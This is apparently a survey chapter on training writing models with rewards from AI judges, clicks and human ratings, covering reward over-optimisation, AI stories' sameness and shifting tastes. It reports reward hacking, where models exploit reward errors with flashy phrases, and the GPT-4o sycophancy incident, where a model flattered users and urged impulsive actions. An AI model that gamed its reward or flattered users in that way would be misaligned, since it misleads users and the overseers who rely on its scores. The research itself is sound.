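In POLARIS, an AI judge's ratings and human annotators' judgments both favored the trained model over its starting model, but the AI ratings implied a much larger gain. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had also supplied the training reward. Its ratings, based on comparisons of finished stories, imply on the usual Elo scale that POLARIS-9B would beat its starting model 87% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 68% of the time. For the human annotators, who read answers to different prompts, the figures were 67.5% and 51.2%. Motwani and colleagues' results are more reassuring, since GPT-5.2's estimates of 69% to 74% are close to the human figure of 70.5%.

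The assumption is probably safest while the model still writes badly and its faults are obvious, and the human evaluations mostly cover this case because they compare improved models with weak starting points. It is less safe once the stories are good. GPT-5.4 gave its own stories an average of 72.4 on the POLARIS rubric and the human anthology stories 68.7. Readers might agree, but many of the reward models that Xia and colleagues tested also rated AI stories above better human ones. A model trained on such a judge's scores would learn to write less like the human stories.

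Short, conventional texts are easier. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, trained a small model to write Chinese greetings for festivals and other occasions. Human experts rated 57.6% of the original model's festival greetings as excellent. That share rose to 90.0% after the model learned to imitate good examples, and to 95.0% after further training with an AI judge. For less common occasions, such as buying a new car, it rose from 53.8% to 86.2% and then to 92.4%. A separately trained reward model did almost as well as the judge when the writing model had first learned from examples, but without them training never stabilized.

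The judge in this experiment was also unusually accurate, correctly sorting 85.5% of 2,000 test greetings into good and bad. The researchers had labelled a greeting good if many users had clicked on it and copied it, and bad if few had.

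## What audiences click, buy and finish

The AI judge of Chinese greetings learned from messages that users had clicked and copied. Such choices are revealed preferences, as opposed to stated preferences, which are what people say they like when asked. Websites, shops and video services constantly log revealed preferences by recording how often they showed an item (its impressions) and how many people clicked it, liked it, bought it or watched it to the end. The click rate is clicks divided by impressions.

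Clicks, like Reddit upvotes, can depend on an article's subject, its place on the page or the hour it appeared, as well as on the writing. A reward model trained on raw click rates would learn all these influences together.

### How a randomised test isolates the wording

Upworthy, an American website that relied on readers sharing its articles, tested several combinations of headline and image for each article by showing each visitor one combination at random. All the combinations led to the same article and ran over the same hours with the same mix of visitors, so any difference in click rate came from the headline, the image or chance. If two combinations had the same image, the difference came from the headline or chance.

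Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published 32,487 of these tests, run from January 2013 to April 2015, in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. According to *LOLA* (2024), the tests contain 150,817 versions, 538 million impressions and 8.2 million clicks, an overall click rate of 1.5%. A typical test had four versions, about 14,300 impressions and 201 clicks, according to *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024).

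Randomisation can fail without anyone noticing. In a 2024 correction, Matias and colleagues warned that 7,004 of the tests, about 22%, may not have assigned visitors at random. *TEA-Time* (2026) attributes the problem to a misconfigured cache, which showed everybody the same version at any given time instead of choosing one for each visitor. If one headline ran in the morning and another in the evening, the difference in clicks might reflect only the time of day. The archive's team found that the error did not materially affect six earlier studies, but advises researchers to leave out the affected period when confirming a finding.

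### How many impressions a comparison needs

Clicks are rare, so each impression carries little information. Suppose that one headline has a true click rate of 1.0% and another 1.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, a test needs roughly this many impressions for each version:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

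The factor 7.85 comes from 80% power and a 5% significance level. With click rates of 0.010 and 0.012, the required sample size per group is 7.85 × 0.0218 / 0.000004, or about 43,000.

Upworthy's tests were much smaller. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) reports a median of 3,178 impressions per version across 3,603 tests with two versions. A test of that size would detect the difference between click rates of 1.0% and 1.2% only about 12% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the better headline's rate would have to be about 1.8%. But the 1.2% headline would still get a higher click rate in the test than the 1.0% headline about 78% of the time. A reward model can therefore learn from thousands of such tests, as it can from single votes by annotators.

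Purchases are even rarer than clicks. If one in fifty people who click buys something, the two headlines lead to purchases on 0.020% and 0.024% of impressions. Detecting that difference takes about 2.2 million impressions per version, which is why developers often train on clicks even when they care about sales.

### From counts to a score

In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, a preprint from the company Sigmine, Jung and An (2026) compare several ways to train a model on Upworthy's counts. They fixed their main comparisons before running them. They left out tests from the period with faulty randomisation, trained on tests created before October 2014 and evaluated on later ones. Most of the experiments use Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model with 8 billion parameters.

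One method shows the model all the headlines for an article as options A, B, C and so on. Training then moves the probability the model gives each letter towards that headline's share of the summed click rates. For two headlines with click rates of 1.2% and 0.8%, the targets are 60% and 40%.

The binomial method shows the model one headline at a time and uses the counts directly. It asks whether a reader would click, and the headline's score, s, is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to "click" over "skip". The predicted click rate of headline j for article i is

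r_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α_i + s_ij)))

where α_i stands for the appeal of the article itself. Training adjusts the model to maximise

sum of [clicks × log r_ij + (impressions − clicks) × log(1 − r_ij)]

which is highest when the predicted rates make the recorded clicks as probable as possible.

The appeal term, α, keeps a headline from getting credit for its subject. An article about a film star might get a 5% click rate with a dull headline, while one about pension rules gets 1% with an excellent headline. Without α, the model would learn to give high scores to any headline about film stars. The program sets each article's α so that the predicted clicks for all its headlines add up to the actual total. The scores then need to account only for differences between headlines on the same article. A lead of 0.18 means about a fifth more clicks, which would raise the pension article from 1.0% to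 1.2% and the film star's from 5% to nearly 6%.

When the model compares two headlines for one article, α is the same for both and cancels. The score s can then serve as a reward for a model that writes headlines, a use Jung and An suggest but did not test.

The binomial method gives more weight to articles with more clicks, which should help because their click rates are more reliable. It picked the winning headline 87.4% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the method based on shares. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to +2.0 points, so the binomial method did not pass the test the researchers had set. The two methods are nearly equivalent when click rates are low and every headline gets about the same number of impressions. Training only on which headline won, without the counts, lowered the binomial method's accuracy by 1.9 points. The researchers also tried one appeal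 term for all articles together, but the training run failed, so they couldn't measure how much the separate terms contribute.

### Asking a model or training it on clicks

Using the click data at all mattered much more than how the researchers used it. Before training on click shares, the Qwen model was asked which of two headlines it would click, and it chose the more-clicked one in 53.7% of 2,892 pairs, barely better than guessing. After training, it reached 86.5%.

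| Model | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Asked which headline got the higher click rate | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier | Trained on numerical summaries of the headlines | 74.7% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | Trained on click counts | 83.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Trained on click shares | 86.5% |

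Asking the models in more elaborate ways didn't close the gap. On a subset of 600 pairs, Opus reached 73.7% when it reasoned at length and voted five times on each pair, and a panel of simulated readers reached 71.0%. On the full set, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only 71.2% even when it saw the ten most similar training pairs and their winners before each decision. Asking the Qwen model to predict the click rate raised its accuracy only to 57.0%, so the wording of the question explains little of its poor result. The amount of training data made a larger difference. The method based on shares scored 77.8% with a quarter of the articles and 84.5% with half.

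Jung and An made the test easier by using only the most clearly separated pair from each experiment and dropping experiments with no significant difference, about a third of the total. Picking the best of all the headlines for an article is harder. The model trained on shares did this 46.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% for guessing, although many of the recorded winners probably won by chance.

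One difference between the models' answers and readers' clicks involved question marks. In the test pairs, headlines with a question mark tended to lose to those without one. The untrained Qwen model tended to choose headlines with question marks, and Opus avoided them less than readers did. After training, Qwen avoided them about as much as readers had. Nobody asked human readers the same question, so it's unclear from the study whether people also say they like these headlines and then skip them.

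### Likes, news and watch time

All the headlines came from one publisher, whose readers arrived mostly through social media, and their tastes may have changed since 2015. So Jung and An repeated the comparison on other behaviour. They prompted Sonnet 5.5 and also used separately trained versions of Qwen.

| Behaviour | Test items | Guessing | Sonnet, asked | Qwen, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
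| Likes per view on short videos | 200 videos | 50% | 58.0% | 78.0% |
| News clicks, given the reader's history | 3,000 lists of headlines | about 22% | 38.6% | 38.1% |
| Watch time on short videos | 1,000 pairs | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% |

For likes, the models had to predict whether a video was in the top or bottom quarter from its title, its category and a written description of four frames. The 20-point advantage depends on those descriptions. With only titles and categories, the scores were 59% and 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the skill may also be superficial, since a model given only the length of the title scored 68.6% on an earlier set of 942 videos. In a smaller comparison that matched title lengths, training with the descriptions still gave an advantage of about 15 points, but the interval ran from 3 to 27.

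News clicks depend much more on who is reading. Giving both models a person's past headline clicks raised their accuracy by about nine points. On new readers, the trained model did no better than Sonnet. These results agree with the earlier measurements of private taste.

The models could barely predict watch time. Given the captions of two videos shown to the same person on the same day, they had to predict which one the person had watched to the end or for more than 18 seconds. Adding the viewer's history raised Sonnet's accuracy to 59.4% but left the trained model's at 56.1%. Captions may reveal too little about the videos, so a model that could process the videos themselves might do better.

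The video likes and news clicks also lack Upworthy's random assignment. A recommendation system chose what most people saw, so an item can have a high like rate because the system showed it to people likely to enjoy it. The watch-time test avoided this problem by using videos that the service inserted at random.

### Advertisements trained on clicks

Predicting clicks is useful for training only if a writing model can use the predictions to get more clicks. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) tested this on Facebook in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. Meta offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their text in several ways and lets them choose which versions to run. The first versions of the tool's language model learned by imitating selected ads. The researchers added training on click rates to produce an improved version, AdLlama.

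The data came from advertisers who had already tried several human-written texts with the same image, title and target audience. The text with the higher click rate won each preference pair, which gave about 7 million pairs for training a Bradley-Terry reward model. Facebook's system favours versions that perform well, so two texts may not have reached exactly the same kinds of people.

The reward model picked the winner of new pairs only about 57% of the time. Jung and An's figure of 86.5% isn't comparable, because they kept only clearly separated pairs. Advertisements needed just 2,000 impressions to qualify. At that minimum, an advertisement with a true click rate of 3.3% would beat one with 3.0% only about 71% of the time, so even a perfect judge would often disagree with the recorded winner.

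The writing model then learned to maximise

score from the reward model − β × distance from the starting model − α × length

where β and α set the strength of the penalties. (This α has nothing to do with an article's appeal.) The length penalty was necessary because the model otherwise wrote texts that were too long. After too much training, the score kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant, so the researchers chose an earlier version with the help of a second reward model and a small number of human judgements.

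From February to April 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. Over ten weeks, AdLlama raised the click rate by an estimated 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the benefit is probably real but its size is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their text, but not more advertisements.

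A reward model that was right 57% of the time was accurate enough to improve results with real audiences. The result applies to the whole tool, since advertisers chose the texts and could edit them. AdLlama was compared with another AI model, so the result doesn't show whether it writes better advertisements than people do.

Jiang and colleagues, who all worked at Meta, describe clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which were too rare to train on. They don't report whether sales rose, and they warn that texts that perform well may be less creative. *RELATE* (2026) describes a newer advertising system whose reward combines the quality and variety of the texts with the conversion rate, the share of people who do what the advertiser wants.

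### Why a click is not a liking

A reader decides whether to click before reading the article, so a click mostly measures the reader's response to the headline. Someone who clicks out of irritation, or to learn a fact left out of the headline, leaves the same record as someone who enjoys the article. Jung and An note that readers may dislike click-bait and still click it, though their study doesn't measure how often this happens. Facebook changed its ranking in 2014 to show fewer click-bait headlines, which suggests that the company didn't treat every click as a sign of satisfaction.

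Measuring later behaviour helps only partly. A reader may finish a story only to learn who committed the crime, or abandon a wonderful novel because their train has arrived. What people say they value can also be a poor guide, as in the PRISM survey. A developer who wants readers to be glad they read a story therefore has to ask them about it afterwards, and can use clicks and completion as additional evidence.

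Even direct approval can mislead if people give it too soon. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its account is an early assessment and doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed on their own.

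The tests before release did not stop the update. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The user trial had relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update used as a reward. If people tend to approve of flattery when they read it, a model trained to flatter will do well in both training and the trial. The harm from bad advice usually comes after the user has rated the answer. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

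### Popularity feeds on itself

Counting clicks or downloads also treats people's choices as independent, when people often see what others have chosen and an early lead can attract more choices. Each song has only one real-world history, so it's hard to tell how much of a hit's success came from an early lead.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, solved this by creating several histories at once. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose which songs to play, rated them from one to five stars and could download any they had played. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world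 had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with the counts beside them. In the second, participants who could see the counts got a single list with the most popular songs at the top. Both times, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, and a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than chance would explain. The ranked list increased both effects.

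Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the group that saw no download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (2009) reports that the most popular song in one of the experiment's worlds had 44 of 819 downloads, or about 5%, while the top song in another had 165 of 1,103, or 15%. If downloads were divided equally, each song would get about 2%.

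One follow-up analysis, described in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), found that a song's position in the list mattered about twice as much as the influence of other people's choices. In another follow-up, Salganik and Watts started songs with false download counts. Some songs then stayed popular because they had seemed popular, although the best ones recovered in the long run. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) argues that social influence doesn't have to make a market unpredictable, and that the outcome depends on how the market uses information about popularity.

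Collecting the 43,000 impressions calculated earlier would not solve this problem, because that calculation only holds if people choose independently. A million downloads in one world would measure each song's success there precisely, including the part that came from early luck. A reward model trained on those downloads would learn to give higher scores to whatever the lucky songs had in common. The Reddit upvotes behind LitBench carry a similar risk, since readers can often see how a story has done before they vote. A service can reduce the problem by hiding the counts and shuffling the order for a random part of its audience, and using only those people's choices as the reward.

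## What happens when a taste reward is pushed too hard

A reward learned from people can contain many errors, such as the effect of luck on song downloads. Over-optimisation means training a model so hard on such a reward that its score keeps rising while the quality the score is meant to measure stalls or falls.

### How a good habit becomes a tic

Suppose readers compare pairs of short stories, and a story with one or two striking similes usually beats a story with none. The reward model learns to add a little to the score for each simile. When the policy writes eight drafts for the same request, the drafts with more similes score higher, so training makes similes more likely. The next eight drafts contain three or four similes each, and the draft with the most similes again scores highest. Eventually every sentence has a simile. Readers would hate this, but the reward model's training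 data included no pair in which a story lost because it had too many similes, so the score keeps rising as similes are added.

The similes may not have caused the original preference. Careful writers tend to produce both better similes and better plots, and adding similes to a weak plot doesn't improve it.

### Choosing the best of many drafts

The simplest way to push a reward is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n drafts and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that the reward and one reader's own taste both follow a normal distribution across drafts. Measure each in standard deviations from the average draft, and let r be the correlation between them. Then

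average taste score of the chosen draft = r × average reward of the chosen draft

For abstract paintings, even a perfect average of everyone's ratings would correlate at only about 0.45 with one person's. If a reward had that correlation with a reader's taste, the highest-scoring of 16 drafts would average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on the reward but 0.80 on the reader's taste. For the best of 1,000, the figures would be 3.24 and 1.46. The reader would gain less than half as much as the reward score indicates, and about one time in five would like the best of 16 less than an average draft.

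In this model, extra drafts never do harm. Real errors can be worse, because some are rare and very large. Suppose that one draft in 200 contains a phrase that the reward model wildly overrates, so that the draft gets the top score whatever else is in it. If these drafts are of average quality, the reader's results change completely:

| Drafts | Reader's taste, normal errors only | Reader's taste, with the overrated phrase |
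|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 0.01 |

With 16 drafts, there is only an 8% chance that at least one contains the phrase. With 1,000, at least one almost always does, and the program picks a draft that contains it. This reader would do best if the program chose from about 40 drafts.

Reinforcement learning can push a taste reward further than best-of-n because it changes the model that writes the drafts. A phrase that appeared in one draft in 200 can end up in every draft. The model can also start producing texts that it would almost never have written before training and that the reward model was not trained to judge.

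### How the true score rises and falls

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then pushed the smaller models' scores as high as they could.

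They measured the amount of pushing by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true score R followed two curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the reward model's errors lower it. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results from up to 1,000 drafts, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

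Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than guessing. Gao and colleagues showed that normally distributed noise couldn't explain the fall in true scores, because with such noise they would keep rising with the reward. They attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

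Methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of curve fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of people's. Correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

More recent work asks how far a given number of comparisons allows a developer to push. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model

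gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given request. If p is close to 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 21%. The formula also suggests increasing K roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape fitted the results very closely.

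These experiments used general requests, including code and mathematics. The true scores came from a single reward model, so those scores lacked the kind of disagreement found among many readers.

There is much less data on creative work. The closest match to these curves is the decline Motwani and colleagues saw in stories after about 100 training steps on a single criterion. Meta's advertisements and one version of Alibaba's writing model also got worse as training continued.

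### Striking phrases that mean little

The best-known symptom in fiction is the "eyeball kick", a flashy phrase that impresses at first glance. The blogger Nostalgebraist borrowed the term from the poet Allen Ginsberg in his essay *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, which found these phrases throughout the stories of DeepSeek's model R1. The blog Astral Codex Ten quotes several from R1 and an experimental OpenAI model. In one, a woman's shadow comes loose and lies "coiled beneath the kitchen table like a serpent made of smoke". Many pair something abstract with something physical, such as grief with cloth, and the same few images (echoes, whispers, rivers, heartbeats) recur.

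Astral Codex Ten argues that the models learned these phrases because raters with little training liked them. Such phrases are easy to produce, appeal to people who read quickly, and become irritating only after many repetitions. This is a plausible but undocumented guess about how the two models were trained. An early version of the POLARIS rubric produced purple prose, which is better evidence that a reward can have this effect.

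If the guess is right, the problem goes beyond the one Gao and colleagues measured, which was a reward model departing from its raters. Even a reward model that copied hurried raters perfectly would reward eyeball kicks, because the raters chose them. Gao and colleagues name this second gap, between what people pick and what they want, as the main thing their experiment leaves out.

### What AI stories have in common

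AI stories would still look different from human ones without the flashy phrases. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) compared 10,272 published human stories with 51,336 by five AI models. A language model inferred a writing prompt from each human story, and each AI model wrote a story from that prompt. Other language models then compared stories to find 304 features that might differ, and recorded those features for every story.

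| Feature of the story | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Conveys emotion through bodily sensations | 81% | 38% |
| Has no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| Protagonist's choice resolves the plot | 69% | 46% |
| Protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| Refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |

A classifier that used only plot, character and other features unrelated to style separated human from AI stories with a score of 93.2% on a measure that weights both groups equally. Rewriting clichés and purple prose in 278 of Gemini's stories lowered the score only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

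Several of these habits resemble ordinary writing advice taken too far. Teachers tell beginners to show fear through a tight chest instead of naming it, and to let the hero's decision settle the plot. AI stories named emotions outright only 8% of the time, compared with 29% for human stories. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, but Russell and colleagues did not compare models before and after reward training, so the habits could also come from the models' earlier training or from the prompts. Readers also did not judge whether the habits make the stories worse. The human stories had already passed an editor, while the AI stories were used as generated. Pangram, which sells AI-text detection, helped fund the research with credits for running language models.

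### Why the outputs become alike

AI stories also varied less across the features than human stories did. The human story was the most unusual of the six versions for 57.8% of prompts, compared with about 17% by chance. But many different authors wrote the human stories, so some extra variety is to be expected.

A reward pushes towards sameness even when it makes no mistakes. Suppose that training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The best possible policy then has

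new probability of a text ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The earlier audience chose spare prose over ornate prose 58% of the time, which gave spare prose a lead of 0.32 in reward. If the starting model writes each style half the time, training with a penalty of β = 1 makes it write spare prose 58% of the time, matching the audience. With β = 0.1 it writes spare prose 96% of the time, and with no penalty it writes only spare prose.

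*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of sameness, collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. A program turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models seemed to give mainly two answers, that time is a river or that time is a weaver.

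*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes much of this. The original study compared its results with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11 because they concern different things. The 2026 paper instead used answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the stricter comparison.

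The metaphors were, if anything, more concentrated than the original description suggests. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% compared time to a river and 3.3% to weaving, with many rarer images making up the rest. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study measured how often they do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned a small pilot with online participants because they suspected that most of the answers came from AI. Without reliable human answers, it is unclear how much narrower the models' range of metaphors is than people's.

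Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of 750 answers. Reward models and AI judges matched the average human rating less well on answers of similar quality and on answers people disagreed about. Some of this decline would occur with any judge, since correlations shrink when the answers differ less. Still, these are the cases that matter once a model writes competently, and a judge that scores two equally good answers differently will train the policy to stop producing one of them.

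Agreement on sensible answers is weak evidence that a judge won't reward fluent nonsense. Before using the judge's scores as a reward, a developer could test it on literary-sounding passages that mean nothing, alongside plain ones that make sense.

### The prize disputes

In 2026 there were several disputes over whether AI-written stories had won prizes judged by experts. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, which regards Pangram's detector as nearly infallible, summarises reports on them by The Atlantic, CNN and El País.

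In October, The Atlantic reported that Pangram had classified the story that won the Caine Prize for African Writing as AI-generated. The author's agency says the work is his own, and the organisers' investigation was still open when the newsletter appeared. Earlier in the year, Pangram had flagged four winning stories from the 2025 and 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and none from the previous thirteen years. The writers denied using AI to write them. After examining drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, the Commonwealth Foundation concluded that AI had not written the stories. It declined to share its confidential evidence with Pangram's chief executive, who had offered to withdraw the accusations if the evidence convinced him.

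The Algorithmic Bridge puts the detector's false alarm rate at 1 in 24,000. At that rate, four false alarms at one prize would be very unlikely. But an average rate may not hold for every kind of prose, and mistakes on similar stories would not be independent. A Kenyan essayist, also quoted by Astral Codex Ten, argues that ChatGPT's style resembles the formal English that Kenyan schools teach for exams. However, Pangram scored all 25 earlier Caine winners as human, which counts against it flagging African writing in general. Still, a score can't show who wrote a particular story, or whether an author used AI to draft it or only to edit it. The drafts and notes are more direct evidence, but outsiders can't check them.

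Researchers use prizes, among other human judgements, as labels for training reward models, so uncertainty about whether some recent winners came from AI is a problem. If some did, a reward model trained on them would learn to prefer the style that earlier rewards had produced.

### What the remedies achieve

The usual safeguard is to limit how far the policy moves from its starting model, either by stopping training early or by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. It could keep the true score from falling later, but at any given distance from the starting model, the true score was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

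Fresh human labels address the cause more directly. When people judge the policy's latest stories, the one with a simile in every sentence finally loses a comparison, and the reward model learns that there can be too many. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add

β × d × log k

to the final true score, or about 1.4 × β × d for four rounds. This is a prediction from their formula, which they did not test, and it assumes that every round behaves like the first. The Pong program that learned only from early comparisons is older experimental evidence for the same remedy. Fresh labels won't help against eyeball kicks if the new raters like them as much as the old ones did.

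Using several reward models can remove errors that they don't share. In the earlier example, one draft in 200 contained an overrated phrase. If two reward models overrate different phrases and the program uses the lower of their scores, only one draft in 40,000 will contain both phrases, and a set of 1,000 drafts will include such a draft about 2.5% of the time. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which combining reward models reduced over-optimisation. But if both models learned from the same raters, they may well overrate the same phrase, and the second model won't correct the error. Adding new criteria during training, as Motwani and colleagues did, is another way to avoid relying on one fixed score.

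A developer can also reward variety directly:

reward = quality score + λ × distance from the other drafts

where λ sets how much variety is worth. The difficulty is measuring distance. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to increase variety without any training, by rewording the request. Telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled one measure of the variety in their pooled answers. Among answers with an identifiable main idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers had no identifiable idea at all. They did not test whether the metaphors were any good. A policy trained on the same kind of distance could likewise earn its bonus by varying its wording.

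None of these remedies specifies whose taste the reward should serve. A reward that captured all of one person's stable taste in abstract paintings would correlate at about 0.84 with that person's ratings. The picture it ranked highest out of 16 would score about 1.49 on that person's taste, slightly more than the picture ranked highest out of 1,000 by a perfect average of everyone's taste. Personal rewards tested on real people's choices have so far brought much smaller gains.

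## Keeping up with tastes that change

Even a perfect model of a person's taste describes that taste as it was when the person gave the ratings. Training data can be old. The Upworthy tests ended in April 2015, so a model trained on them in 2026 learns what attracted readers eleven years earlier. How much this matters depends on how fast tastes change and why. People change as they age, audiences follow fashions, readers tire of a style they see too often, and an AI system can alter what its own users like.

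### How far one person's taste moves

Comparing repeat ratings over short and long gaps can show whether someone's taste has changed or the person is merely inconsistent, which two sets of ratings a week apart can't do. Noise lowers the correlation between the two sets by the same amount after a week or a year, while real change lowers it further as the gap grows. *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* (Pugach, Leder and Graham, 2017) mentions an earlier study in which nine adults judged simple shapes about five months apart. The correlations were around 0.6 to 0.7, not far below the one-week figures for faces and paintings. The comparison is loose because the items differ, but it gives no sign of rapid change.

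Their own experiment compared age groups. They asked 76 people aged 3 to 99 to rank four sets of eight pictures by preference, then to do it again two weeks later. The pictures were paintings and photographs of landscapes and people.

| Age group | People | Average number of places each picture moved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 2.06 |
| 7 to 9 | 9 | 1.20 |
| 11 to 16 | 11 | 1.32 |
| 20 to 22 | 16 | 1.07 |
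| 30 and over | 12 | 1.21 |
| Elderly (average age 74) | 15 | 1.69 |
| Random ordering | – | 2.63 |

Students were the most consistent, and very young children and the elderly were the least, which contradicts the stereotype that tastes are changeable in youth and settled in old age. The groups were small, and the elderly participants were Austrian while the others were American. Pugach and colleagues also report an average rank correlation of only 0.27, which is hard to reconcile with the table. Across the whole sample, the eight pictures moved about 1.4 places on average, which usually corresponds to a correlation between 0.6 and 0.7.

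Because each age group contained different people, the experiment shows how consistent people are at each age, not how a person's taste develops over a lifetime. Measuring that would take repeated ratings from the same people over decades.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger set of repeated judgements, about moral choices. In three to five sessions over up to two weeks, 404 people decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When the same pair came up again, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often for difficult pairs. The researchers also trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was only −0.12. Prediction errors were 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least consistent people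 than for the 147 most consistent, and in three of four tests errors grew as the training answers aged. Over a fortnight, most people showed a lot of noise and a little drift, though tastes in stories may behave differently.

### Fashion, fatigue and the AI's own influence

An audience's taste can change even if no one in it changes their mind. In the earlier example, 60% of readers preferred spare prose, which won 58% of all choices. If new readers arrive and the share who prefer spare prose falls to 40%, it wins only 42% of choices. Asking the original readers again would not reveal the change.

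Fashion also changes individuals' tastes, though the evidence here is mostly descriptive. *About the Need for a More Adequate Way to Get an Understanding* notes that even independent car companies seem to adopt the same period features at the same time. It also describes how habit sets a standard, so that people used to the yellowed varnish of the Mona Lisa in the Louvre typically dislike the more colourful version from Leonardo's studio in the Prado.

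Repeated exposure can raise or lower liking. According to *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, ratings tend to fall when people judge the same thing repeatedly, but rise when people see it several times before rating it. These effects may be short-lived. In one experiment cited by Pugach and colleagues, exposure made people prefer familiar faces and unfamiliar natural scenes, but both shifts had disappeared a week later.

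These experiments repeat the same item, whereas someone who reads many AI stories meets the same literary devices in different stories. Studies of AI art often can't measure the effect of this repetition either. *Dual-pathway processing of AI-generated Chinese ink painting*, for example, showed each viewer every picture only once. A developer could measure this kind of fatigue directly by putting one device into ten different stories and tracking how readers' ratings change from one story to the next.

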